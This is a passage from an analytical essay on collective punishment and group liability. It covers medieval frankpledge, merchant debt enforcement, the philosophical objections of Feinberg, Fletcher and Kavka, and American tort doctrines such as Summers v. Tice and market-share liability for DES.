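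Each tithing also had one or two "chief pledges", men of some wealth and standing who had to pay when the others could not. This was a way to make watching worthwhile without charging everybody the full amount. If one man expects to pay 100 by himself, cutting the risk by two percentage points is worth 2 to him, while the total bill stays at 100. He also needs enough influence over the others to act on the incentive, and chief pledges presumably had it. Dillbary and Miceli mention records of chief pledges paying their lord to remove a man from the tithing, and historians presume he was a troublemaker. That suggests some monitoring, although expelling a thief may only move the problem to another tithing.

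Frankpledge is weaker evidence about unidentified culprits than its reputation suggests. The half-mark penalty Dillbary and Miceli cite was for an offender's escape, although they describe the system as punishing crimes by an unknown member. Neighbours often knew who had run away. Frankpledge may have been better at getting them to seize a known criminal than to name an unidentified one.

The hue and cry obliged everyone nearby to chase a criminal, who might be a stranger. In 1285, Edward I made the people of each hundred, a subdivision of a county, pay for robberies if they failed to produce the robbers. Dillbary and Miceli present this as a penalty that became too weak because too many people shared it. But William Morris, the historian they quote, was explaining why Edward changed the law, and the weak penalty he described was the earlier one on the tithing. That penalty, half a mark,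 had lost so much of its value by then, he wrote, that it no longer spurred people to catch a fugitive neighbour, with whom they often sympathised.

Large groups will probably still do less to police themselves. A formal model by Francesco Parisi and Giuseppe Dari-Mattiacci, which Dillbary and Miceli summarise, suggests that the members of a tribe have less incentive to keep order as the tribe grows larger and richer, because more of them leave the work to others. English law sometimes avoided this problem by letting a victim sue two or three wealthy inhabitants for the whole loss. They had no right to recover a share from their neighbours, so any rich man in the district had more reason to keep order than if the loss had been split equally.

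The Riot Act of 1714 used a different incentive. People whose property rioters had damaged could claim compensation from the hundred, which raised the money through a general tax. The hundred had to pay even if the authorities caught and punished the rioters, so an inhabitant could lower his tax bill only by helping to prevent the riot, not by naming a rioter afterwards.

By 1936, at least 24 American states had passed similar laws. Maryland still has one, and its highest court explained that legislators expected it to deter rioters by spreading the cost across the community. The monitoring condition gives little support to that theory. If a riot does $10 million of damage in a city of 500,000 people, each person pays $20, and few people would confront a mob to reduce the risk of losing that amount. The law makes more sense as a threat to the city government, which must pay the whole bill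 and controls the police.

Merchants may provide the best historical example of self-policing. The economic historian Avner Greif described how many European towns enforced debts in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. If a merchant from Genoa borrowed money in Florence and went home without repaying, a Florentine court could seize the goods of other Genoese merchants in Florence. They had done nothing wrong, but they and their town had a strong interest in making the debtor pay, because otherwise trade between the two cities would suffer. Unlike the court in Florence, the court in Genoa could reach him at home. A lender therefore needed to know only which town a borrower came from.

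Lars Boerner and Albrecht Ritschl, whom Dillbary and Miceli cite, argue that shared liability gave merchants a strong reason to form guilds, control who could join or leave, and monitor the members. A group needs such arrangements if no member is willing to do the monitoring alone. But the debtor's identity was known, so the practice is better evidence that groups can discipline a known offender than that they can find an unknown one. Greif argued that the system later broke down partly because towns grew, which made it easier for a merchant to lie about where he came from.

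Lanni (2017) shows in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* that the self-policing explanation fits only the punishment of boards of magistrates, the groups of officials who jointly ran parts of the government. In most other cases, Athenians punished groups to deter offenders directly, rather than by getting members to monitor one another.

### Keeping the peace without an enforcer

Groups sometimes threaten each other when no government has authority over them. In *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation*, the political scientists Fearon and Laitin (1996) asked why ethnic groups live together peacefully far more often than they fight. Their model has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that no one gains by abandoning if everyone else keeps to it.

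In a "spiral" equilibrium, people expect any dispute between members of two groups to spread quickly to everyone else in both. They avoid cheating members of the other group because doing so may start a conflict that harms everyone. This is a threat of collective punishment by private individuals, and as long as the threat works, nobody has to carry it out. But people must believe that the dispute would spread, and they must have enough to lose if it did. The danger is that an accident could start a conflict. If two groups trade a thousand times a month and one deal in a thousand goes wrong through carelessness or misunderstanding, they can expect about one dispute a month that threatens to spread.

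With "in-group policing", people ignore an offence by a member of the other group because they expect his own community to find and punish him. The offence then does the groups much less harm, since everyone else can keep trading. But the offender's community has to know who he is and be willing to punish him, and the victim's community has to trust it to do so. A secretive offender, or one whose neighbours admire what he did, would be a serious problem.

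Fearon and Laitin give a range of examples suggesting that both spirals of retaliation and in-group policing occur in practice. In-group policing is not itself collective punishment, because the victims' group leaves the innocent alone, but it is the behaviour that Levinson hopes the threat of a group penalty will produce. Fear of a spiral could push a community towards policing itself, but only if the other side holds back long enough for the community to find the culprit. Elders gain nothing by finding a thief if outsiders have already burned down their neighbourhood in retaliation.

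### What members gain from silence and lies

Members of a threatened group may find easier ways to protect themselves than monitoring one another. Dillbary (2021), in *The Case Against Collective Liability*, argues that shared liability can weaken the incentive to monitor and encourage people who know the culprit to keep quiet or lie, alone or together. He also thinks it can help service providers, such as doctors, engage in harmful practices. His examples of collective liability include surgical teams that must jointly pay for a misplaced sponge, and families who lose their public housing because one member was involved with drugs.

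A surgical team illustrates the first problem. If the lead surgeon alone must pay 100 for a sponge left in a patient, he has good reason to check for one. If a court instead divides the 100 among ten team members, more people have a reason to care, but none has enough reason to count the sponges.

A witness can also profit from staying silent. Suppose the ten would split the bill of 100 equally if nobody named the culprit, but he would pay all of it if somebody did. A nurse who saw what happened would save 10 by naming him, and he would lose another 90. If he paid her 30 to say nothing, she would be 20 better off than if she had named him, and he would be 60 better off. The other eight would each pay 10 that they would have saved if she had named him.

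Overextraction removes the culprit's motive for that bribe. If each of the ten members must pay 100 when nobody names him, and he would pay the same 100 if somebody did, he saves nothing by keeping them quiet. But overextraction also makes false accusations far more tempting. Miceli and Segerson point out that innocent members gain from naming someone whether or not he is guilty. A successful lie saves each of them 100 under overextraction, compared with 10 under an equal split.

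The table compares incentives when an incident causes harm of 100 and a named culprit must pay 100 alone. It assumes the appointed member in the last row is innocent.

| If nobody names the culprit | Total paid | Value to an innocent member of cutting the risk by two points | Value to him of getting somebody else blamed | What the culprit saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten members split 100 | 100 | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
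| Each of the ten pays 100 | 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 0 |
| One appointed member pays 100 | 100 | 2 for him, 0 for the others | 100 for him, 0 for the others | 100 |

Appointing one member keeps the total down, but the others then have no financial reason to tell him anything. A chief pledge who wanted the truth had to rely on his standing in the village to get it.

A severe penalty can also make a group help hide the crime. Posner imagined a law under which the government executed the relatives of murderers. Relatives would watch one another more closely, but they might also kill a family member who seemed likely to commit murder, and hide the killing better than he could have hidden his own crimes. Fewer people would start families. Even if the law deterred some murders, it could cause more deaths than it prevented. If murders fell from 100 to 90 and the government executed two relatives for each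 one, 270 people would die instead of 100.

Posner concluded that collective punishment should be highly exceptional. He thought it most likely to be worthwhile when the penalty is very mild or the offence would do very great harm, and in either case only if punishing the individual is not enough.

Laboratory results also count against self-policing. Dillbary, Metcalf and Stoddard (2021) found in *Incentivized Torts* that group liability can encourage wrongdoing, and Chapkovski found in *Strike one hundred to educate one* that collective sanctions were ineffective overall.

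### Making honest reports pay

These problems depend on the rules that let members escape the penalty. Dillbary offers a proposal that he says would reduce strategic behaviour and avoid the need to identify the culprit. The summary in Boston College Law Review's *BCLR February 2021 Issue* (2021) describes it as a way to keep the benefits of collective liability in certain situations.

An enforcer who wants members to identify the culprit should give immunity only for accusations that investigators can confirm. Suppose that each member would otherwise pay 100, and that investigators confirm 80% of true accusations and 10% of false ones. On average, a true accusation then saves an innocent member 80 and a false one saves 10, so members still have a reason to lie. The enforcer could remove that reason by charging a further 20 for any accusation that fails. A true accusation would then save the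 member 76 on average, while a false one would cost the liar 8.

The charge would also silence some honest people. A witness would speak only if he thought he had better than a one-in-six chance of proving his story. Somebody who had glimpsed the culprit in the dark might keep it to himself, even though his evidence could have helped if combined with somebody else's. The enforcer could avoid this by charging only people who knowingly lied, if he could tell lies from honest mistakes.

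The enforcer must also decide who benefits from a proven report. If it frees the whole group, every witness may wait for another to risk reprisals. If it frees only the person who made it, witnesses will hurry to be first, but the enforcer will go on punishing other people he now knows are innocent. It would be better to free everyone except the culprit and pay a reward to the first witness. The reward has to be larger than the culprit's best bribe, and investigators need to check the evidence just as carefully, because a reward also tempts people to lie.

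None of this restores the incentive to prevent the offence. To do that, an enforcer could excuse members who had warned him about the culprit beforehand, but he would do better to excuse only those whose warnings were specific enough for him to act on. Suppose any warning gave complete protection from a penalty of 100, and the effort of sending one was as bad for a member as a penalty of 0.1. Members would then gain by warning about anyone with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an incident, and the enforcer would soon have more warnings than he could read.

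## The moral case against punishing the innocent

Economists weigh the suffering of innocent people against the benefits of collective punishment. Many philosophers and lawyers reject that approach because they believe a state may punish only people who deserve it. In their view, jailing the innocent twin in Grand Rapids would be wrong even if it prevented several rapes.

In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), the philosopher H. D. Lewis wrote that if he had to name an especially certain ethical principle, it would be that nobody can be responsible for another person's conduct "in the properly ethical sense".

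Joel Feinberg's *Collective Responsibility* (1968) breaks desert into three conditions. Normally a person has to answer for a harm only if he caused or contributed to it, he was at fault, and the harm resulted from that fault. A drunk man sitting in a parked car when somebody drives into it may be at fault for drinking, but his drinking did not cause the crash. The innocent twin meets none of these conditions.

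Feinberg accepted that the law sometimes makes people pay when they are not at fault. Someone who blasts rock or keeps wild animals must pay for accidents however careful he was, but he chose the activity and can take precautions. A company that guarantees an employee's honesty must pay if the employee steals. In such cases liability passes to somebody else, but Feinberg denied that guilt ever does, so the company owes money without being guilty of the theft.

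Opponents also object that an enforcer who harms an innocent person to influence others uses him merely as a means, which Immanuel Kant held to be wrong. As the law professor George Fletcher notes in *Collective Guilt and Collective Punishment* (2004), in one version of this argument it is wrong to punish anyone as a deterrent, since even a guilty prisoner becomes a means of protecting everyone else. In a more moderate version, the state may make an example of a guilty person, because his crime has already made him liable to punishment.

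The objection is stronger against self-policing than against direct deterrence. Self-policing works only if the innocent fear punishment, whereas direct deterrence would work as well if the innocent twin escaped abroad. A supporter of direct deterrence could therefore call the harm to the innocent a side effect, like damage to nearby houses when an army bombs a munitions factory. That defence is weak when a judge has to sentence each brother separately, and it does not answer the objection that the innocent do not deserve punishment.

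### When almost everyone is guilty

Blackstone's ratio holds that it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to be punished. It therefore forbids punishing even two suspects when only one is guilty. Taken literally, however, it stops protecting the innocent when the guilty outnumber them by more than ten to one, which happens when more than about 91% of the group is guilty.

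Legal philosophers discuss an imaginary case in which 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, while the other refuses to take part. A distant witness sees that one prisoner stayed out of it but cannot tell which, and there is no other evidence. Every prisoner says that he was the one who refused.

Many people are reluctant to convict any of the prisoners, even though each is 96% likely to be guilty and courts probably convict some defendants on weaker evidence. Acquitting them all would free 24 killers to spare one innocent man, while Blackstone's ratio was ten guilty to one innocent.

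A court that convicted all 25 prisoners would know that it was punishing an innocent man, which may explain the reluctance to convict them. Dillbary and Miceli argue that punishing the innocent in such cases is a choice, although lawyers usually treat it as an error. But ordinary justice is less different than it looks. Suppose courts convict the defendants in 25 unrelated trials, each of whom is 96% likely to be guilty. On average, they will convict one innocent person, and there is only a 36% chance that they will convict none. Over a few years, they are almost certain to punish some innocent people. A judge who tried only one of the prisoners from the yard would also not know whether he was punishing an innocent man.

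A better explanation is that the evidence has nothing to do with the individual. If the defendant had been the man who refused, the witness would have told the same story. An eyewitness who claims to recognise a defendant can also be wrong, but he probably would not have picked out that defendant if the defendant had been innocent. The innocent prisoner also has no way to defend himself, because 24 guilty men can say whatever he says.

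Convicting everyone would weaken deterrence too. If prisoners know that a court will convict everyone in the yard, a man who cannot stop the attack faces the same punishment whether or not he joins it. So even someone who cares only about preventing crime should want evidence about each prisoner.

These are good reasons to think that a high probability of guilt is not enough for a conviction. They become harder to accept as the numbers grow, because acquitting all 10,000 prisoners would free 9,999 killers. A group with a single hidden culprit is an easier case for the objectors, because the suspects' average probability of guilt is at most 50%, and here too the evidence does not distinguish between them.

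### Whether the others share the guilt

Supporters of collective punishment often reply that the other members of the group are not really innocent. Feinberg imagined a bank robbery to show the many degrees of involvement. Two men rob the bank. One friend approves the plan, another lends them a gun, and a third drives the car. The driver's uncle then shelters them. All six are guilty of the robbery. One neighbour finds out and does nothing, and another takes a bribe to keep quiet, so each is guilty of a lesser offence. An acquaintance sees the robbers enter the bank with suspicious bulges in their pockets but does not want to get involved. He commits no crime, though Feinberg thought he deserved some blame.

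What each of these people deserves depends on what he knew and did. Fletcher makes this point against Alan Dershowitz, a lawyer who proposed in 2002 that Israel name a Palestinian village in advance and bulldoze houses there after the next terrorist attack. Dershowitz defended the plan partly as punishment for complicity, in proportion to each person's involvement. Fletcher agrees that such punishment should be proportionate, so that a rapist might get twenty years, a man who held the victim down ten, and a man who cheered one. But the plan did not include a trial for each villager who would lose his home.

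An enforcer who cannot tell which members knew about the crime faces the original problem again. Suppose one of five suspects is the culprit, two others knew and kept quiet, and the other two knew nothing. If the enforcer fines all five for keeping quiet, he still punishes two innocent people.

Individuals are even harder to blame for failing to prevent a crime. Feinberg described a thousand good swimmers on a beach who watch a man drown. Any of them could have saved him, so all are at fault. He contrasted them with passengers on a train that the outlaw Jesse James is robbing. They could overpower him if they all rushed him, but he might shoot one or two of them first. Feinberg thought that no individual passenger was at fault for failing to be a hero, but that the group was at fault because it was badly organised. But he pointed out that whatever harms a group harms its members, so a penalty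 for the group's failure would fall on blameless people. A protester who fails to restrain a stranger in a crowd seems more like a passenger than a swimmer.

Sometimes every member of a group has the same fault, but only one has the bad luck to cause harm. Feinberg's example was people who drive home too fast after drinking at parties. One of them hits a pedestrian, but the others may be no better than he is. Similarly, five firms might all skip a safety test before one of them causes a disaster. The other four hardly seem innocent. But if an inspector can prove that they skipped the test, he can fine them for that without waiting for a disaster, and if he can't, he is only guessing that they did.

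Fletcher believes that a whole nation can be guilty, but he uses this idea to argue for leniency. In *Liberals and Romantics at War* (2002), he suggests that Germany's guilt for the Holocaust was a reason to reduce the punishment of Adolf Eichmann, one of its organisers, not a reason to punish bystanders. He mentions a case in which the German Supreme Court treated a Soviet agent who carried out assassinations in Germany as a mere accessory, because the KGB had been the dominant party. If shared guilt justifies punishing the group, culprits can also cite it in their own defence.

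Supporters could answer that there is no fixed amount of guilt to divide. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's example of several people pushing a boulder off a cliff onto a car. An extra pusher would not make the others any less responsible. On this view, everyone in a group can be fully guilty, but only if each of them took part.

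### Whether they accepted the risk

People sometimes agree to be held responsible for one another's actions, as business partners do. The US Navy sometimes cancels shore leave for a whole crew because several sailors have misbehaved. Few people would call this a grave injustice, because the sailors chose to enlist and the penalty is small.

Feinberg thought even criminal penalties could be just on similar terms. He defended medieval frankpledge because people knew the rules beforehand and the penalties were neither arbitrary nor retroactive. But he required that the group already be very close-knit, that professional policing be impossible, and that members expect the arrangement as part of normal life and have some control over the people they answer for. He thought modern groups almost never meet these conditions. He also thought individual responsibility had reduced people's privacy, because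 police need to be able to look into anybody's life to find individual culprits.

The twins never agreed to answer for each other, and people do not choose the village or country in which they are born. Dershowitz tried to solve this problem by arguing that, since Palestinians would be warned of the policy in advance, the destruction of the houses would be "entirely their own fault". Fletcher replied that this leaves out the army that bulldozes the houses. It also treats the attackers and those who lose their homes as if they were the same people.

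Advance notice alone does not give anyone a right to punish. A robber who announces that he will rob everybody on a certain street has given fair warning, but people who have to use the street have not consented. Acceptance of the risk matters only if a member of the group could reasonably have stayed out and the enforcer had a right to set the terms. A company that applies for a licence to handle explosives comes much closer to meeting these conditions than a villager does, but it has probably agreed only to pay money, not to let anyone imprison its staff for a rival's crime.

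### Whether they are only sharing a cost

If nobody can identify the culprit and the suspects pay nothing, the victim usually bears the loss. Some defenders of group penalties therefore see them as a way to share that loss, without implying that everyone who pays is guilty. The philosopher Erin Kelly, in *Reparative Justice*, argues that a duty to repair harm can rest on weaker kinds of fault than criminal punishment requires, as long as the burden is lighter. Kelly cites the political theorist Avia Pasternak, who has written about how the burden of collective punishment falls on a group's members. On this view, a member may owe part of the group's burden even if he is not guilty.

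People accept such burdens in ordinary life. Feinberg described a philosophy department that admitted a student because two professors had volunteered to supervise his dissertation. A year later, one had left and the other was dead. Nobody else wanted the work, so the department broke its promise. None of the remaining professors had promised anything personally, but one of them would have had to supervise the student if the department had been forced to keep its word. Citizens likewise have to repay what earlier governments borrowed. Fletcher thinks it is no stranger for them to inherit a duty to compensate people their state has wronged.

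A suspect group may not share such an institution. The innocent twin has no more duty to compensate the victim than anyone else in Grand Rapids. Firms that all profited from the same dangerous product have a closer connection to the harm, and courts have sometimes made them share liability for it.

The idea of a shared cost also limits how much the enforcer can charge. It can justify splitting the cost of the damage among the members, but not overextraction, in which each member pays the whole amount. A defender of overextraction therefore has to justify most of the charge on other grounds. Prison cannot be justified as a shared cost, because locking up five people does not repair the damage.

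### Whether a successful threat harms anyone

Supporters can also reply that if a threat prevents the crime, nobody innocent suffers. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) explores this idea for nuclear weapons. A country may be able to prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. But retaliation would kill millions of innocent civilians, and by then it would be too late to prevent the attack.

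Kavka was interested in situations that meet four conditions:

- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence.
- This intention would very probably prevent it.
- The harm he threatens is very large, but not much larger than the harm he hopes to prevent.
- If the threat failed, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out.

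The defender also cannot rely on bluffing, perhaps because spies would find out.

Most people believe it is wrong to intend to do something wrong. If a man resolves to kill his neighbour the next time the neighbour insults him, he is a bad man even if the insult never comes. Kavka argued that the defender is different, because he forms his intention so that he never has to act on it. If forming it would probably prevent a catastrophe, he may be right to form it, even though acting on it would be wrong.

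A rational and morally good person who knows that retaliation would be wrong cannot sincerely intend it. He may therefore have to corrupt himself by coming to care more about revenge than about innocent lives. Or he could hand control to vengeful people, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka compared someone who corrupts himself to a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent gang. The youth risks later killing somebody deliberately, which is different from risking an accidental killing.

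Kavka did not argue that it would be right to carry out the threat, and few threats against a suspect group meet his conditions. Police trying to stop people breaking windows, for example, are not preventing a catastrophe. In *Devil's Bargains*, the philosopher David Lewis praised Kavka for separating the paradoxical cases from the others. Lewis added that forming a deterrent intention might be wrong for independent reasons, such as being too risky or unlikely to succeed.

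An enforcer who makes many threats will have to carry some of them out. If a regulator threatens twenty separate groups and each threat has a 95% chance of working, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fail. If one does, the regulator must either punish innocent people or let everyone see that it was bluffing.

A threat that sometimes fails can still reduce the number of innocent people who suffer, but it has to be very effective if the group is large. Suppose each crime has one victim and being wrongly punished is as bad as being a victim. With n suspects, the threat must then prevent more than n − 1 crimes for every crime that still happens. That means more than one crime if there are two suspects, and more than 199 if there are 200.

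### Companies and states

Some people who would never jail both twins might be less troubled by fining two companies. A company cannot suffer in prison, and it may seem strange to call it innocent.

Philosophers disagree about whether an organisation can be guilty of anything. Fleming (2020), in *Leviathan on Trial*, describes Deborah Tollefsen's example of a committee that intends something none of its members intends. Three people vote on whether an applicant to a PhD programme meets each of four criteria. Each voter thinks the applicant fails at least one, so none would admit her. But she gets two votes out of three on every criterion, so the committee admits her. By contrast, Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, agrees with critics that groups cannot act or intend in the way that the usual, Kantian idea of blame requires. She still thinks people can reasonably blame companies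 and states for harm, but says this blame belongs to the group as a whole and cannot be divided among its members.

Punishing a company for what its rival did is unfair whether or not companies can deserve punishment. If they can, a company that obeyed the law does not deserve any, just as the innocent twin does not. If they cannot, only the people connected with the company matter, and they are innocent of the rival's offence too. The objection may still be weaker than it is for the twins, depending on who those people are and how much they lose.

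Suppose one of five chemical companies has poisoned a river and a regulator fines each of them $50 million. The shareholders usually lose first. They chose to invest, and they cannot lose more than they put in. Some probably own shares in the rival companies too. An investor who owns 1% of each company loses $2.5 million, the same amount she would lose if the regulator fined only the culprit $250 million and the culprit could pay.

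Workers are in a worse position. If an innocent company closes a factory to pay the fine, its workers lose their jobs, and they could not have spread that risk by working for all five companies at once. Customers may also face higher prices. A company that has to pay alone cannot easily raise its prices, because its customers would go elsewhere, but if all five expect to pay for one another's spills, they can all charge more. Meanwhile, the manager who caused the spill may have moved to another job.

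Citizens have a stronger complaint than shareholders, because most of them did not choose their state and cannot easily leave it. Fleming quotes Pasternak's argument that if states are moral agents, a court could try them, publicly condemn them and, where appropriate, punish them. Public condemnation might do ordinary citizens very little harm, but a financial penalty could mean higher taxes or worse hospitals for people who opposed the crime, or who were children when their government committed it. Citizens of a dictatorship have less control over their government than citizens of a democracy, so there is even less reason to make them bear its punishment.

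Even if companies can be guilty of crimes, Fleming sees two further problems with punishing states. Many states lack the internal organisation that lets a company act as one agent. And because the worst international crimes have no time limit, a court might punish a state for something its government did centuries ago. He would rather keep the present system, in which courts punish individuals and states owe only reparations, such as compensation, apologies and reform of their institutions.

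### What each side would have to concede

Opponents who insist that the state must never knowingly punish an innocent person have to accept that some guilty people will go free, including the 24 killers in the prison yard. They also have to explain why they accept ordinary courts, which inevitably convict some innocent people every year. If they object even to making the threat, they must reject it even when it would very probably prevent a catastrophe. Many would make an exception in that case, but they would then be accepting that the wrong can be outweighed, and would disagree with the economists only about how much it should count.

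Supporters have to admit that they would knowingly harm people who do not deserve it. In some cases they can avoid this by proving that particular members helped the culprit, or by punishing only groups whose members freely accepted the risk. They can also limit the group's penalty to the cost of the harm, although that will often be too little to deter anyone. To go further, they have to argue that preventing crimes is worth harming the innocent, and be willing to inflict that harm when a threat fails.

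## The compromise of limited liability with a chance to clear oneself

Besides capping the amount owed and letting members clear themselves, supporters of limited liability require that the penalty be money and that everyone who pays was careless or profited from the risky activity. These conditions would protect the innocent twin in Grand Rapids, who faced prison and had not been careless.

American courts worked out most of this position in lawsuits over injuries, where the victim wants compensation and somebody has to bear the loss.

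### Two hunters and a surgical team

In November 1945, Charles Summers went quail hunting with Tice and Simonson. A quail flew up between them, and both men fired at it from 75 yards away, although they could see Summers behind it. One pellet hit him in the eye and another in the lip. Both men used 12-gauge shotguns and the same size of shot, so nobody could tell whose pellet had damaged Summers's eye.

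Normally a victim has to prove that the defendant probably caused his injury. Summers could show only a 50% chance for each man, which is not quite enough. But in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California held each man liable for all the damages unless he could prove that he had not caused the injury. The judges reasoned that both men had been negligent, and that both might escape liability if Summers had to prove which of them had hit him. The two men could divide the damages between themselves. Summers collected the cost of his injury only once, so this is not overextraction.

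A right to clear oneself helps only a suspect who has convincing evidence. Tice argued that Simonson had admitted to others that he fired the shots, but the trial judge evidently did not believe it.

One of the hunters may have paid for a wound he did not cause, but he had fired a shotgun towards a man he could see. He is like Feinberg's speeding drivers, who are equally at fault even though only one of them hits a pedestrian. His fault is probably why almost every American state now accepts the rule.

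The same court had gone further four years earlier, in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). Joseph Ybarra woke from an appendix operation with a pain in his arm and shoulder, which grew worse until he could not lift the arm. Medical experts thought pressure had probably caused the injury. Ybarra had been unconscious, so he could not say who was to blame, and he sued the doctors, the nurses and the hospital's owner. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court revived it, holding that such an injury suggested negligence and that the defendants had to explain what had happened. At the second trial, the judge found against all of them.

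Unlike Summers, Ybarra had not shown that every defendant was careless. A nurse who had neither done nor seen anything wrong could have had to pay. The main argument for making her pay is that the staff could find out what had happened and the patient could not, so the threat of liability might make somebody talk. This argument is closer to self-policing than to the compromise. It is weaker for the hunters in Summers's case, since two men who fire at the same moment may not know whose pellet hit.

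### Paying by market share

Drug companies sold a synthetic hormone called DES to prevent miscarriage, and between 1.5 and 3 million American women took it during pregnancy. In 1971 the Food and Drug Administration told the companies to stop selling it for that purpose, because it could cause cancer in the women's daughters. One of those daughters, Judith Sindell, developed a malignant bladder tumour. By then she could not find out who had made her mother's pills, because about 200 companies had made DES to the same formula and pharmacists handed out whichever brand they had in stock.

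Sindell sued eleven companies, and her appeal concerned five of them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California decided that it could not treat those five like the two hunters. One of the hunters had certainly hit Summers, but possibly none of the five companies had made the pills that harmed Sindell.

The judges also considered a federal case about blasting caps, the small charges that set off explosives. Thirteen children injured by caps in the 1950s sued six manufacturers, almost the entire American industry. The federal court thought that all six might be liable because they had jointly controlled the risk by following a common safety standard and leaving some safety work to their trade association. The California judges thought this reasoning did not suit 200 drug companies whose safety standards came largely from the government.

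Instead, four of the seven judges created a new rule. The victim must sue companies that together sold a "substantial share" of the drug. Each company pays a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell's birth. In 1988 the court added that no company has to pay more than its own share, even if the victim receives less than she lost.

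Suppose a victim's damages are $1 million and four firms have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the market. They pay $400,000, $300,000, $200,000 and $100,000. The smallest firm pays even though there is a 90% chance that it did nothing to this victim.

The judges defended the rule by looking at many cases together. If the four firms harmed 1,000 women, each of whom lost $1 million, the smallest firm harmed about 100 of them and should owe about $100 million. It pays that amount if it gives each of the 1,000 women $100,000, although most of the money goes to women it did not harm.

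This defence does not work for a harm that happens only once. If one of the four firms causes a single explosion, the smallest firm either caused it or did not, and no later cases will even out the error. The defence also assumes that every firm's product is equally dangerous, which was true of DES because the pills were chemically identical.

Market-share liability discourages firms from selling a dangerous product much more than it encourages them to make it safer. The judges seem to have expected it to do more for safety. If the smallest firm sells half as many pills, it harms 50 fewer women and its bill falls from $100 million to about $50 million. If it instead makes each pill half as dangerous, it also harms 50 fewer women, but it still has 10% of the market and must pay 10% of the remaining $950 million. It saves only $5 million, unless it can persuade the court that its pills were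 safer.

### Firms that can prove their innocence

Nearly 500 DES cases were pending in New York when its highest court decided *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). Like the Californian court, it divided the damages by market share. But it held a company liable even if the company proved that it had not made the pills that harmed a particular victim. Only a company that had never sold DES for use in pregnancy was exempt.

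They reasoned that each company was paying for the risk it had created for the public, not for one woman's injury. A company that escaped liability because its pills had a memorable shape, or because it had supplied only certain drugstores, would enjoy a "windfall", since it had been no more careful than the others.

Whether the smallest firm gains from clearing itself depends on who else can use the evidence. Suppose its pills looked unusual and half of the 1,000 victims' mothers remember whether they took them. The firm can then clear itself in 450 of the 900 cases it did not cause. But 50 of the 100 women it harmed can identify it and claim the full $1 million each. In each of the other 500 cases, it pays a tenth of that amount. Its total bill is still $100 million, so it gains nothing.

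The firm gains if the evidence works only in its favour. Suppose its delivery records clear it in 450 cases but cannot show that anyone took its pills. It then pays a tenth of the damages in 550 cases, or $55 million, for $100 million of harm. A court could correct this by raising the firm's share in those cases to about 18%, since it caused 100 of the 550. But that would require figures for local markets, which California's courts spent years trying to work out before they ended up using the national market.

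The New York rule also has a drawback that the judges did not discuss. A company that can clear itself has a reason to keep good records and make its product easy to trace, which makes the culprit easier to find next time. If proof of innocence makes no difference, the company loses this reason to spend money on records and tracing.

Judge Mollen, who dissented in part, would have let companies clear themselves and held each of the others liable for the full damages. The majority replied that a small firm with ordinary-looking pills could then owe the full amount in every case in the state. In an earlier compromise, Washington's highest court let companies clear themselves and presumed that the rest had equal market shares. A company could pay less by proving that its real share was smaller, but those that could not had to make up the difference.

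The table shows who pays the $1 million if the smallest firm proves that it did not make the pills. For Washington, it assumes that the largest firm has lost its sales records and that the two middle firms have kept theirs.

| Rule | 40% firm | 30% firm | 20% firm | 10% firm | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| New York | $400,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
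| Washington | $500,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Mollen's dissent | up to $1,000,000 | up to $1,000,000 | up to $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

Only New York makes a firm pay even after it has proved its innocence, so its rule falls outside the compromise. The other courts release such firms, and must then either leave the victim without full compensation or make the remaining firms pay more.

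Many courts have refused to go even as far as California. The law professor Mark Geistfeld reports in *The Doctrinal Unity of Alternative Liability and Market-Share Liability* (2006) that no more than twenty states had decided the question, and nine of them had rejected market-share liability. They usually objected that it breaks the link between paying for an injury and having caused it. Geistfeld thinks this is inconsistent, because nearly all courts accept the hunters' case, in which the victim also could not prove who had injured him. In his view, both rules let a victim prove that a group of wrongdoers caused the harm, and both then divide the damages fairly among the group.

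### Why criminal courts rarely do this

Criminal courts generally refuse to convict when they cannot tell which suspect committed the crime. The prosecution must prove each defendant's guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and it cannot do that when two people are equally likely to have done it. It also cannot make each of them prove his innocence. This is why the Illinois appeal court reversed the convictions of the twins in the shooting case.

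The higher standard of proof in criminal cases only partly explains why criminal courts treat suspects differently from civil courts. In the hunters' case, an innocent person may lose money whatever the civil court decides, because if it holds neither hunter liable, the injured man has to pay for an injury that was not his fault. If a criminal court acquits two suspects, nobody else has to serve the sentence instead.

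There are exceptions when the suspects acted together or when each committed a crime of his own. The California judges in *Summers v. Tice* noted that an Oregon court had applied the hunters' rule in a criminal case. Many earlier courts had justified holding both shooters liable by treating them as partners in a single act, though the *Summers* judges thought this stretched the idea of acting together. Prosecutors can often avoid having to prove whose pellet hit by charging each man with shooting recklessly.

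### Charging every polluter for the excess

Regulators face a similar problem when several farms or factories pollute the same river. They can measure the total pollution downstream, but often can't tell how much came from each source. In 1988 Kathleen Segerson proposed taxing every polluter for all pollution above the best achievable level, and paying each of them a subsidy when total pollution falls below it. In *Total Liability for Excessive Harm* (2005), Cooter and Porat kept the charge but dropped the subsidy.

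This example adapts their figures. Three factories each do 150 of harm. Each could reduce this to 100 at a cost of 25, and any further reduction would cost more than it was worth. The regulator therefore sets a target of 300 for their total harm.

Suppose two factories have cut their pollution and the third is deciding whether to. If it doesn't, total harm will be 350, which is 50 above the target, and each factory will have to pay 50. The third factory can avoid that charge by spending 25 to cut its pollution, so it does. Total harm is then 300, which meets the target, and no factory is charged.

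If the regulator instead divided the excess equally, the third factory would pay only 16.7 for failing to cut. It would save money by continuing to pollute, and so would the others.

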